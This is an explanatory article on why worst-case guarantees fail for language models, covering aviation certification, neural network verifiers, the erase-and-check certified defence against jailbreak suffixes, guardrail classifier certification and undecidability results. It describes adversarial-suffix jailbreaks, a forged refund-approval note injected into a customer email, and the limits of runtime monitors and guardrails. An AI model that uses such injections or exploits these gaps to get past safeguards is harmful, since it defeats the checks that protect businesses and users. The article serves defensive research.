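# Why guarantees over every possible input fail for language models, and what can replace them

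## What "correct on every input" means in safety-critical engineering

Safety-critical engineering deals with systems whose failure can kill or injure people, such as flight controls and railway signals. Before such a system goes into service, its developers must show a regulator that it will behave acceptably. For software, the strongest evidence is a whole-input-space guarantee, which is a proof that a stated property holds for every input the software can accept. Computer scientists have worked on such proofs since the 1960s, and Airbus has used them for parts of its airliners' software.

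Large language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, accept any text as input. Companies also connect them to email accounts and payment services, where a wrong output causes damage directly. Nobody has a proof that such a model behaves safely on every input, but engineers can get a range of weaker guarantees. Writing out the full guarantee first, for a program simple enough to have one, makes it easier to see what each weaker one lacks.

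### The guarantee for an ordinary component

Take a routine that sorts lists of whole numbers. Call the routine f, call the set of lists it accepts X, and write f(x) for the list it returns on the input x. The guarantee then reads:

for all x in X, the property P(x, f(x)) holds.

P is the specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable. For sorting, P requires that f(x) be in ascending order and that it contain exactly the numbers in x, each appearing as many times as it does in x. The second requirement is easy to forget, but without it a routine that always returned an empty list would pass.

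Testing cannot establish the formula, because ten 32-bit numbers can form 2³²⁰ different lists, roughly 10⁹⁶, which is too many to check. A proof can cover all of them by reasoning from the structure of the code, without examining any particular list. Suppose the routine finds the smallest number and swaps it into first place, then finds the smallest of the rest and swaps it into second place, and so on. After one pass, the smallest number is first. If the k smallest numbers are in order after k passes, the next pass puts the right number in place k + 1. By induction, the finished list is in order, and it still contains all the original numbers because the routine only swaps them.

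The set X has to be specified as carefully as P. Programmers specify both in a function contract, which consists of a precondition that says what inputs the routine may receive and a postcondition that says what must then be true of the output. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) traces the idea to work by C.A.R. Hoare in 1969. For example, a routine that looks up a name by repeatedly halving an alphabetical list has the precondition that the list is alphabetical, and if it isn't, the routine can return a wrong answer without violating its contract. So even in textbook cases, "every input" means every input in a declared set, and some other part of the system has to keep the inputs inside that set.

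### What aviation certification requires

Commercial aviation has the best-known rules for software of this kind. The main standard is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA issued in 2011 and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts as one way to show that aircraft software is fit to fly. Its central discipline is requirements tracing. Developers refine the requirements for an aircraft system into high-level requirements for the software, and then into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. They then write the source code and compile it. At every step, they record which earlier items each new item came from.

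Suppose one requirement is that a fuel pump must stop when the tank is full. The records link it to a low-level requirement about a sensor reading, the lines of code that act on the reading, the test cases for those lines, and the test results. The links run both ways so that developers can trace them forwards to find functions that nobody implemented and backwards to find code that the design didn't call for, according to NASA's software guidance. DO-178C requires developers to show that no such extra code remains.

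The tests cover inputs within the normal range and abnormal inputs outside it. A supplement to the standard lets developers replace some of this testing with proof. At Airbus, as Moy and Ledinot describe, an engineer writes a precondition and a postcondition for each function, and a theorem-proving tool then tries to show that the code meets them. Airbus has done this for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the military A400M. The supplement also requires evidence that "for all input conditions, the required output has been specified." This is the same formula as for the sorting routine, but it applies to each function separately. Airbus states its high-level requirements in ordinary language and tests the assembled software. The proofs also rest on assumptions, such as the range of values a sensor can deliver, which engineers have to justify separately.

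For the aircraft as a whole, regulators demand correct behaviour within declared conditions and a very low probability of dangerous failure, rather than perfect behaviour on every input. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) takes the declared conditions from the airplane's flight manual, adds the changes that emergency procedures bring, and includes turbulence, lightning and similar hazards up to a severity that certification standards set. Within those conditions, the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it has to be. Developers assign each piece of software a level based on how severe the effects of its failure could be. The table lists the FAA's probability limits and the number of objectives that DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, attached to each level, as counted by Rushby (2011) in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*.

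| Failure condition | Typical effect | Probability allowed per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | about 10⁻³ | D | 28 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C | 57 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ | B | 65 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | about 10⁻⁹ | A | 66 |

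In addition, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

Rushby gives two rough calculations behind the figure of one in a billion. The first assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in all. Each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If none of those hundred conditions is to occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. The second calculation starts from the accident record of aircraft that flew before software took over so many functions. They had about one serious accident per million hours, and system failures caused a tenth of those. Dividing that rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour among the same hundred conditions again gives about 10⁻⁹ for each.

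Neither calculation gives a score for a piece of software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the warning in DO-178C that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate for it. Software does not corrode or wear out as metal does, and a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever those exact circumstances recur. The table shows that the two scales correspond only loosely. From level B to level A, the tolerated failure rate drops a hundredfold, while the list of objectives grows by one (the standard also requires people outside the development team to carry out some of the objectives).

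Rushby calls this a conundrum: the targets are rates, but the evidence is all about correctness. He connects them, building on earlier work by other researchers, through the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it would never fail dangerously however long it ran. Perfect software cannot fail, so:

probability of failure ≤ (probability that the software is imperfect) × (probability that it fails, if imperfect).

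Nuclear regulators assume the software is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and ask for enough random testing to push the second below about one in a thousand. Aviation regulators in effect set the second factor to 1 and rely on careful development to shrink the first. Rushby doubted that this factor gets as low as 10⁻⁹. Judging from in-flight incidents, he put the failure rate of recent aircraft software nearer 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse, and thought level A might reduce the chance of imperfection only to about one in ten thousand. He also found that essentially all the known failures of flight software came from mistakes in the requirements P, which the code met, and none from programming errors.

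So the fair comparison for a language model is with a discipline that proves some functions correct, tests the rest, and has never shown all of an aircraft's software to be perfect. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible because nobody can list all their states, or impractical because it would take too many tests. It relies instead on disciplined development, which depends on having requirements that developers can turn into code.

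### Language models and agents

Machine learning removes that link. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe machine-learned functions as inferred from data and conventional ones as coded from requirements. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that a training program adjusts until the model predicts text well. An auditor cannot tell which weights implement a given requirement, or which implement none. American and European regulators are still deciding what to accept in place of tracing, and their approaches differ somewhat.

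The model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Its vocabulary typically has about 100,000 tokens. The prompt is the text that goes into the model, and it usually contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's message and any attached documents. The context length is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once, which is hundreds of thousands for many current models. The model uses the prompt to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, until the answer is complete.

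Two parts of the formula change for a language model. X is finite because the context length is, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of a thousand tokens, which is a page or two of writing. And f is no longer a function of the prompt alone, because the same prompt can produce different answers. One fix is to treat the random draws as a second input r and require P(x, f(x, r)) for all x and all r. This is hard to satisfy, because every token keeps some small probability unless the software cuts off the unlikely ones, so "for all r" covers practically any text the model could emit, including the worst. The other fix is to always take the most probable token, which makes f a function of the prompt again, apart from small rounding differences between computers.

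An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps through tools. The model writes text in an agreed format that specifies a tool and what to do with it. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues. The recorded sequence of inputs, outputs and actions is the agent's trace. An agent's input is not fixed in advance, because each action partly determines the next input, and strangers may have written some of it.

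An online shop might have a customer-service agent that can read incoming emails, look up orders and issue refunds through a payment service. The shop wants the agent to issue a refund if and only if the shop's rules entitle the customer to one. A full guarantee would cover every email anyone could send, including adversarial inputs, which are chosen to make the system fail. One example is a complaint about a broken mug that ends with a forged note from the management approving all pending refunds.

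### Four ways to weaken the formula

Engineers who cannot prove the formula as it stands can change one of its parts. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) is a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised. It covers worst-case guarantees, probabilistic guarantees, run-time checks, and guardrails on inputs and outputs, and finds limits in all of them. The limits depend on which part of the formula has changed.

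**A smaller X.** The guarantee becomes "for all x in X′, P(x, f(x)) holds", where X′ is a set that engineers can cover. The shop could close the inbox and offer a web form with eight reasons for a refund. If the agent sees only the reason, one of three delivery states and the age of the order in days, counted from 0 and capped at 60, there are 1,464 possible inputs. The shop can write a table with the right decision for each, have the agent always take the most probable token, and test every input. It could then guarantee that the agent makes the decision in the table for every form a customer can submit. Aviation also allows this approach. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists "Exhaustive Input Testing" among the alternative methods in DO-178C. But a customer whose problem fits none of the eight reasons gets no help, and with inputs this simple the shop could drop the language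 model and use the table. Practical restrictions are looser. Engineers call the declared range of conditions in which a system is approved to work its operational design domain.

**A probability in place of "for all".** The claim is that P(x, f(x)) holds with probability at least 1 − ε when x comes from a stated distribution of inputs. The shop's staff could grade a random sample of the agent's past decisions and conclude, with 95% confidence, that the agent decides wrongly on at most one email in 200, among emails like last month's. The smaller the error rate they want to claim, the more emails they must grade. *Science of Safe AI* warns that assumptions about the input distribution may not hold in practice and that these methods can miss rare events. Fraud is the bigger danger for the shop. Someone who finds a wording that fools the agent can send it a thousand times, and the error rate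 on last month's emails is then a poor guide to this month's. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure is not a precedent for this case, because the FAA excludes sabotage from the external events that its safety analysis must consider.

**A check on the inputs that occur.** The shop can also check each email that arrives, without predicting anything about future ones. A runtime monitor is a program that checks the trace while the system runs and can block or stop the system. It tests P(x, f(x)) for each actual x before the action takes effect. For the refund agent, a second program compares each refund with the email and the order record, and no refund leaves the shop unless that program finds the customer entitled. This guarantee is only as reliable as the second program. *Science of Safe AI* notes that monitors usually lack the ground truth at run time, and here neither program can check whether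 the mug was broken. The monitor will also block some refunds that customers deserve. A safeguard's false rejection rate is the share of acceptable actions it blocks.

The last option keeps every x but replaces P with a simpler property. It guarantees that "for all x in X, Q(f(x)) holds", where Q depends only on the output or action and is simple enough for ordinary software to enforce. The payment service could keep a running total of refunds for each order and reject any refund that would take the total above what the customer paid. Then no order could cost the shop more in refunds than it brought in, whatever an email contains and whatever the model outputs. This guarantee covers every input because its proof does not involve the model. Engineers only need to verify a few lines of code in the payment service, as they would the sorting routine. But Q doesn't cover who deserves a refund,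 so an agent that refunded every order in full to anyone who asked would satisfy it.

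## How network verifiers work and why they do not scale to text

The cap on refunds holds because its proof makes no assumptions about the model's behavior. For small neural networks, engineers can also prove properties of the network itself, using a program called a neural network verifier. The verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set or to find a counterexample, an input that violates it.

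### A network small enough to verify

The best-known success of network verification is on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers trained 45 small networks to do its job. Each takes five numbers as input: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, such as a strong left turn or "clear of conflict", and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

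In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked these networks with their verifier, Reluplex. One of their ten properties is that "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score when another aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer. They wrote that situation as a range for each of the five inputs, so a proof covers every combination of values inside those ranges.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original runs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three of the 13 tools settled all 186 pairs of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each pair. They proved the property for 139 pairs and found counterexamples for the other 47. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built one of the three tools, which came second overall, in two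 months with an AI coding assistant.

Another set of problems in the competition came close to requiring a guarantee over every possible input. It used networks that control machines whose state consists of two to six numbers, and the safety properties had to hold in every state within declared bounds. Three tools settled all 12 problems, half of them with a proof. So a learned component can have a guarantee over its full range of inputs if the network is small and its inputs are a few numbers.

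### Splitting cases and propagating bounds

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results and adds a constant. The most common type, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), then replaces a negative total with zero. A ReLU is therefore either on, passing its total through unchanged, or off. Once a solver has fixed which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can find the formula's largest and smallest values exactly.

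Take a network with one input x between 0 and 2, two units, and an output y that adds them up:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1), h₂ = max(0, 1 − x), y = h₁ + h₂.

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 3.5. An exact solver goes through the combinations of on and off:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Inputs x | Formula for y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | on | 0 to 0.5 | 1 − x | 0.5 to 1 |
| on | on | 0.5 to 1 | x | 0.5 to 1 |
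| on | off | 1 to 2 | 2x − 1 | 1 to 3 |
| off | off | none | | |

The last combination requires x to be both below 0.5 and above 1, so the solver discards it. In the other three, y is at most 3, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many values of x.

A network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off states, or about 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It first looks for a solution that may break the on-or-off rule at some units, then repairs those units one at a time. It considers a unit's on and off cases separately only when the repairs keep failing. This works well on some networks and badly on others, and Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete.

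Bound propagation takes much less computation. It pushes a range of values through the network layer by layer, without determining which units are on. In the example, x lies between 0 and 2, so 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 3, and h₁ between 0 and 3. Likewise, 1 − x lies between −1 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 1. Adding the ranges puts y between 0 and 4. Since 4 is more than 3.5, the method fails to prove the property, even though it is true. The bound is too loose because it adds the largest h₁, which occurs at x = 2, to the largest h₂, which occurs at x = 0.

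This method is sound, which means that it never approves a system that violates the specification. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the computed set always contains every true output, so any property that holds for every output in the set also holds for the network. But the method isn't complete, which means that it can reject a system that meets the specification. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the "stupid mistakes" that come from loose bounds.

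Verifiers can tighten the bounds by tracking how each unit depends on the input. They can do this exactly for linear steps, and for other steps they use a linear approximation with a margin of error, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes. In the example, the linear bounds are h₁ ≤ 1.5x and h₂ ≤ 1 − 0.5x. Adding them gives y ≤ 1 + x, which is at most 3, and that proves the property without splitting.

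When the lines are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem in two and tries again on each part. This is called branch and bound. If it splits the example at x = 1, where unit 2 switches off, even plain ranges are enough, giving y ≤ 2 on the left and y ≤ 3 on the right. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in 2025 and 2026 combined branch and bound with bound propagation on graphics processors.

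### The largest networks in the 2026 competition

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties the organisers set for this network. Each property concerns one photograph and small changes to it, which affect anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values. Such a proof is called a local certificate because it covers only inputs close to one given input, so the 18 proofs leave almost every photograph uncovered.

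Language models use a different design, the transformer, which is harder to verify. Its central operation, attention, multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and a verifier has to approximate many of these multiplications. The competition's image-reading transformers had only about 70,000 weights, in two or three layers. Their designers had shrunk them on purpose and replaced one standard component with one that is easier to verify. With a limit of 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved for 123 of 200 images that the label stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255.

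The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200. That result is hard to check because the designers had already removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. The organisers also counted ten of ACT's answers on other problems as incorrect. Seven more of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect answer, including α,β-CROWN, which had one. Even a sound method therefore depends on a correct implementation.

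By comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, has 8 billion weights, nearly 60 times as many as VGG-16 and over 100,000 times as many as those transformers. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion. The closest result for a real language model is *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which gives certificates for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. The certificates cover how attention behaves inside the model when the numbers that represent the text shift slightly, but they don't cover what the model writes.

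Better hardware would help somewhat. Standard implementations have to fit the weights and the bounds on a single graphics processor, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts two techniques used to train large models to split this data across several processors. But extra memory doesn't make the bounds tighter. Each approximation adds some slack, the next layer starts from the wider range, and after enough layers the bounds are too wide to rule anything out.

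### Why text has no small neighbourhoods

Even if verifiers could handle a trillion weights, they would still need a set of inputs to check, and nobody has found a good one for text.

The number of possible prompts is not enough to explain why verifiers don't scale to text, though it is the usual explanation. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to test but, as with the sorting routine, doesn't rule out a proof. VGG-16 accepts far more inputs, about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁰ possible images, since each of its 150,528 colour values has 256 levels. Verifiers can handle large sets of images because colour values have an order. A single range can stand for every shade between two greys, and the network's arithmetic turns that range into another range.

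Tokens have no useful order, so token 5,001 isn't a slightly stronger version of token 5,000. The model first looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. A verifier could draw one box around all 100,000 embeddings and push the box through the network, but the resulting bounds would almost certainly be too loose to exclude any answer. To tighten them, the verifier would have to split the box, and splitting it down to single tokens leads back to the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ cases.

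Local certificates have a different problem. They make sense for photographs because a change of 1/255 in each colour value is invisible, so the correct label stays the same. In text, a small edit can change the correct answer. If a customer writes to the online shop, "I have not received the mug," changing one letter gives "I have now received the mug," and the customer no longer has a claim to a refund. "The parcel never turned up" shares almost no words with the original but deserves the same decision. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) calls it an open problem to find a neighbourhood of token sequences that is both meaningful and practical to check.

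An attacker trying to get past a language model's safeguards doesn't have to stay close to the original text. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) points out that such an attacker has no need to hide the change, unlike someone altering a photograph, who may want it to be invisible. The added text can be longer than the request itself.

Checking every small edit to a prompt also takes a lot of computation. Replacing one token in a 1,000-token prompt gives about 10⁸ variants, and replacing two gives about 5 × 10¹⁵. At a million variants a second, checking all the two-token replacements would take about 160 years.

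One way round this is to verify regions of embedding space, where each sentence is a point. The competition's only text benchmark, safeNLP, does this for classifiers that recognise either medical questions or users asking whether they are talking to a robot. Its designers took example sentences and produced variants of each with typing errors, changed words and paraphrases. An existing language model turned every variant into a point, which the designers described with 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box around the variants of each sentence. The verifiers had to prove or disprove that a small classifier, with about 4,000 weights, gives the same label everywhere in the box. The two best tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving that the label stays the same in 418 and finding counterexamples in 662.

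Neither number translates directly into a result about sentences. A box contains infinitely many points, most of which correspond to no sentence. A counterexample may be one of those points, in which case no user could trigger it. A proof may cover few real sentences beyond the ones the designers used to draw the box. The box may also contain a sentence with a different meaning, for which the required label is wrong. Marco Casadio and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, call this mismatch between geometric regions and the meaning of sentences the embedding gap, and in *NLP Verification* (2025) they propose ways to measure it. Drawing boxes around paraphrases leaves a smaller gap than drawing a ball of fixed size. The proofs also don't cover the language model that turns sentences into points.

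### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues certify something about the text itself instead of working in embedding space. Their method defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. One kind of jailbreak adds a string of tokens, often gibberish, to a harmful request. The defence relies on a safety filter, a separate program that labels a text as harmful or safe.

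In its simplest form, the method assumes the attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of the prompt. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter labels any of these texts as harmful, the method rejects the prompt.

The proof takes two lines. Let P be a harmful request that the filter recognises, and let the attacker add a string α of at most d tokens. One of the shortened texts is then exactly P, so the method rejects P + α. Averaged over a collection of harmful requests, this gives the theorem:

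share of attacked requests that the method rejects ≥ share of original requests that the filter recognises.

The guarantee holds for every α of up to d tokens, however it was produced. With d = 20 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 21 runs of the filter cover about 10¹⁰⁰ possible additions. The proof doesn't depend on the internals of any neural network, so it applies to a filter of any size.

The number of filter runs depends on where the attacker may put the tokens. In the table, n is the length of the prompt, and the last column gives the number of runs for n = 1,000 and d = 20.

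| Where the added tokens may go | Growth in filter runs | Runs for a 1,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | n × d | about 20,000 |
| Scattered anywhere | nᵈ | about 3 × 10⁴¹ |

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. The first was Llama 2, a general language model that they instructed to classify prompts as harmful or safe. It recognised 92% of 520 harmful requests, so its certified rate under attack is also 92%. The second was DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task. It recognised all 120 of its test requests, although a perfect score on 120 examples is compatible with a miss rate of around 2.5%. When they attacked DistilBERT without this protection, 20 added tokens made it pass every harmful request as safe.

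The theorem covers only harmful prompts, and every extra run of the filter is another chance to reject a harmless one by mistake. For additions at the end, the measured false rejection rate was at most about 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with DistilBERT. For blocks anywhere in the prompt, Llama 2's accuracy and speed fell too much to go beyond 12 tokens, while DistilBERT handled blocks of up to 30 tokens in 0.3 seconds per prompt. When the tokens could be scattered, DistilBERT took 4.6 seconds for four tokens and 28 seconds for six. Faster variants check only some of the shortened texts and still catch most attacks, but they lose the guarantee.

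A bigger limitation is that the theorem assumes the attacker starts from a request the filter recognises and only adds to it. The theorem does not cover attackers who reword or translate the request, or who wrap it in a story longer than d tokens.

The method also doesn't fit the shop's problem. In the email about the broken mug, the complaint is harmless and the forged note after it is the attack. Erasing the note leaves an ordinary email that the filter should pass. The theorem only covers additions that disguise a harmful text, so it gives no guarantee for this email.

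### Certifying a guardrail classifier

AI companies often put a guardrail classifier in front of a language model or behind it, to flag harmful prompts or answers. Such a classifier is usually a transformer itself. Most of the network turns the text into a list of numbers x, and a short last step turns x into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The classifier flags the text if the score is above a threshold. Kezins and colleagues verify only this last step. Because harm has no agreed definition, they ran 10,000 toxic texts through the classifier, collected the resulting points, and drew a box around them to serve as the harmful region. The classifier passes if every point in the box scores above the threshold.

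The check is exact and takes a single pass over the coordinates. Because σ is increasing, the lowest score in the box is at the corner where each term wᵢxᵢ is smallest. Suppose the two weights are 2 and −1, b is 0, x₁ ranges from 1 to 3, and x₂ ranges from 0 to 1. The lowest score is then at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, where the sum is 1 and the score is 0.73. This is above a threshold of 0.5, so every point in the box passes.

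Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. All three failed verification at both thresholds tried for each, whether the test used one large box or several smaller ones. They conclude that the classifiers have provable safety holes. For the single box, however, failure was certain in advance, because the box contains all 10,000 toxic texts by construction and some of them already scored far below the thresholds (as low as 0.003 for the Llama classifier, whose threshold was 0.80). Running the classifier on the same texts would have revealed those misses without any verification. When verification does find a new failing point, nobody can convert it back into a text.

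A softer version fits bell-shaped distributions to the points and calculates how much of the probability lies above the threshold. At the standard threshold, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. With a more cautious threshold, BERT's share rose to 100%, even though at least one of the known toxic texts scores below that threshold too. These percentages describe the fitted distributions, which may not match the texts that users send.

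A pass would also have had limited value, because the certificate would not cover harmful prompts outside the region. To see how many there are, Kezins and colleagues built the box from 9,900 toxic texts and tested it on 100 others from the same collection. For the Llama classifier, the most accurate of the three, only 23% of the new texts fell inside. The certificate would not cover kinds of harm missing from the collection, such as help with building weapons. GPT-2's box contained 83% of the new texts, but it also contained many harmless texts, which the classifier would have to flag to be certified.

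The transformer that maps each text to a point remains unverified. If an attacker finds a wording whose point falls outside the box, the certificate does not cover it, however harmful the request.

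## Impossibility results and what they rule out

Several theorems show that some obstacles to verifying language models will remain whatever method engineers try, even though verifiers improve every year. But each theorem depends on assumptions about the model, the verifier or the property, and real systems often violate at least one.

### NP-completeness

Katz and colleagues proved that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions, once found, can be checked in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here a solution is a counterexample, and checking it takes one run of the network. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it, so a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would solve every problem in NP. The theorem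 rules out a polynomial-time verifier only on the assumption that no such method exists, which computer scientists write as P ≠ NP.

A translation from a well-known NP-complete puzzle shows where the difficulty comes from. The puzzle has a row of on-off switches and a list of requirements, such as "a is on, or b is on, or c is off", and asks whether any setting meets them all. Let each switch be a network input between 0 and 1. For the requirement above, the network computes

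1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))),

which is 1 if the switches meet the requirement and 0 if they don't. To rule out half-on switches, it also computes max(0, 2a − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2a) for each switch, which reaches 1 only when a is exactly 0 or 1. With m requirements and k switches, the sum of all these terms can reach m + k only if the puzzle has a solution. So a verifier that tries to prove "the output always stays below m + k" is solving the puzzle, and any counterexample it finds is a solution.

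The theorem is about worst-case networks, so it doesn't rule out a verifier that is fast on particular networks, such as those of ACAS Xu.

Worst-case guarantees are even harder to obtain for transformers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) shows that, for a general class of transformers, no program can always decide whether some input produces a given answer. The problem becomes decidable with fixed-width arithmetic or a limit on input length, but it is still hard. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that deciding whether a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, even with fixed precision. EXPSPACE-complete problems have no fast general algorithm, and this is proven without assuming P ≠ NP.

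### Rice's theorem

A problem is undecidable if no program gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program D could always tell. Someone could then write a program G that runs D on G's own code and does the opposite of what D predicts. G loops forever if D predicts that it stops, and stops if D predicts that it loops forever. D is wrong about G either way, so D cannot exist.

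Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. The proof shows that a perfect checker for any such property would solve the halting problem. If the online shop's agent can write and run programs, for example, no checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever request an unapproved refund.

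1. Take any program M, and ask whether it stops.
2. Write a program T that runs M in isolation and requests an unapproved refund if M stops.
3. Give T to the checker.
4. If M runs forever, T never requests a refund, so the checker must pass it. If M stops, T does request one, so the checker must reject it.

The checker's verdict on T would always reveal whether M stops, and no program can do that.

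Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program a few lines long that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when he wrote. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass any practical test. Pérez-Acle also points out that watching a program for long enough will catch any violation of a ban, but no amount of watching can prove that a violation will never happen.

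A single pass through a language model always stops, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The theorem becomes relevant when an agent can run programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that runs one program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent will run the dangerous program requires solving the halting problem. A list of approved tools doesn't help if it includes a code interpreter, because the agent can pass the dangerous program to the interpreter as data.

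Guardrails on a model's answers have a similar limit. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers a model that can output any text. If some program can decide which outputs are forbidden, that program can serve as a perfect guard, stopping all of them and nothing else. If no program can, every guard that blocks all the forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. But the model may almost never produce those permitted outputs, and the theorem sets no lower limit on the average error rate.

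### Finite systems are decidable but can be infeasible to check

The halting problem is undecidable because it allows unlimited time and memory, which real computers don't have. A deterministic program with finite memory eventually stops or returns to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself, so a checker could in principle decide whether it halts by running it until one of these happens. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, accepts that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to deployed language models, because their context length and numerical precision are finite.

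The number of states can still be far too large. Franco and Gershenson study agents that remember only their last L tool results, each of which can take B + 1 values. A verifier that can only ask what the agent would do in a given situation needs at least

(B + 1)ᴸ + L − 1

queries to be right about every such agent. The proof constructs an agent that passes through every possible memory before repeating one. If the verifier skips any of them, the agent could do something dangerous there. With ten possible results and a memory of 20, the verifier needs about 10²⁰ queries, which would take three million years at a million per second.

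Reading the agent's code or weights can avoid most of this work for some agents, but not all. Even with that access, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

Time limits have a similar effect. If the shop stops every program after T steps, it can check a program by running it for T steps in a sandbox, where its actions affect nothing outside. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. The proof again uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the checker's verdict.

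Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe programs of the longest length, but a 128-step test missed none at any length. Random instructions aren't a good model of the code that agents write, so the exact rates don't apply to that code. Still, the experiment shows that a worst-case theorem can hold while nearly all the programs in a large sample are easy to check.

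### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal argues that no verifier can be sound, complete over the whole input space, and tractable (running in polynomial time) all at once, although any two are possible. An exact solver is sound and complete but sometimes very slow. Bound propagation is sound and quick but rejects some good networks. A verifier that approves everything is complete and quick but unsound.

One part of the argument uses NP-completeness and Rice's theorem. The other concerns how much a verifier can learn from a finite number of tests. Agarwal illustrates it with a simple system that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04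 and 0.06. A verifier that tests no input in that interval gets the same outputs from both, so if it is sound, it must reject both.

Agarwal then calculates how many good systems a sound verifier must reject after n tests. The n tested values divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 intervals, at least one of which has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more. Now suppose the highest acceptable θ is not 0.05 but the midpoint of that interval. All systems with θ inside the interval give the same answers on every test, although those in the lower half are aligned and those in the upper half aren't. A sound verifier must reject them all, so it wrongly rejects aligned systems over a range of at least

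1/(2(n + 1)).

That is 0.05 for nine tests and 0.0005 for 999.

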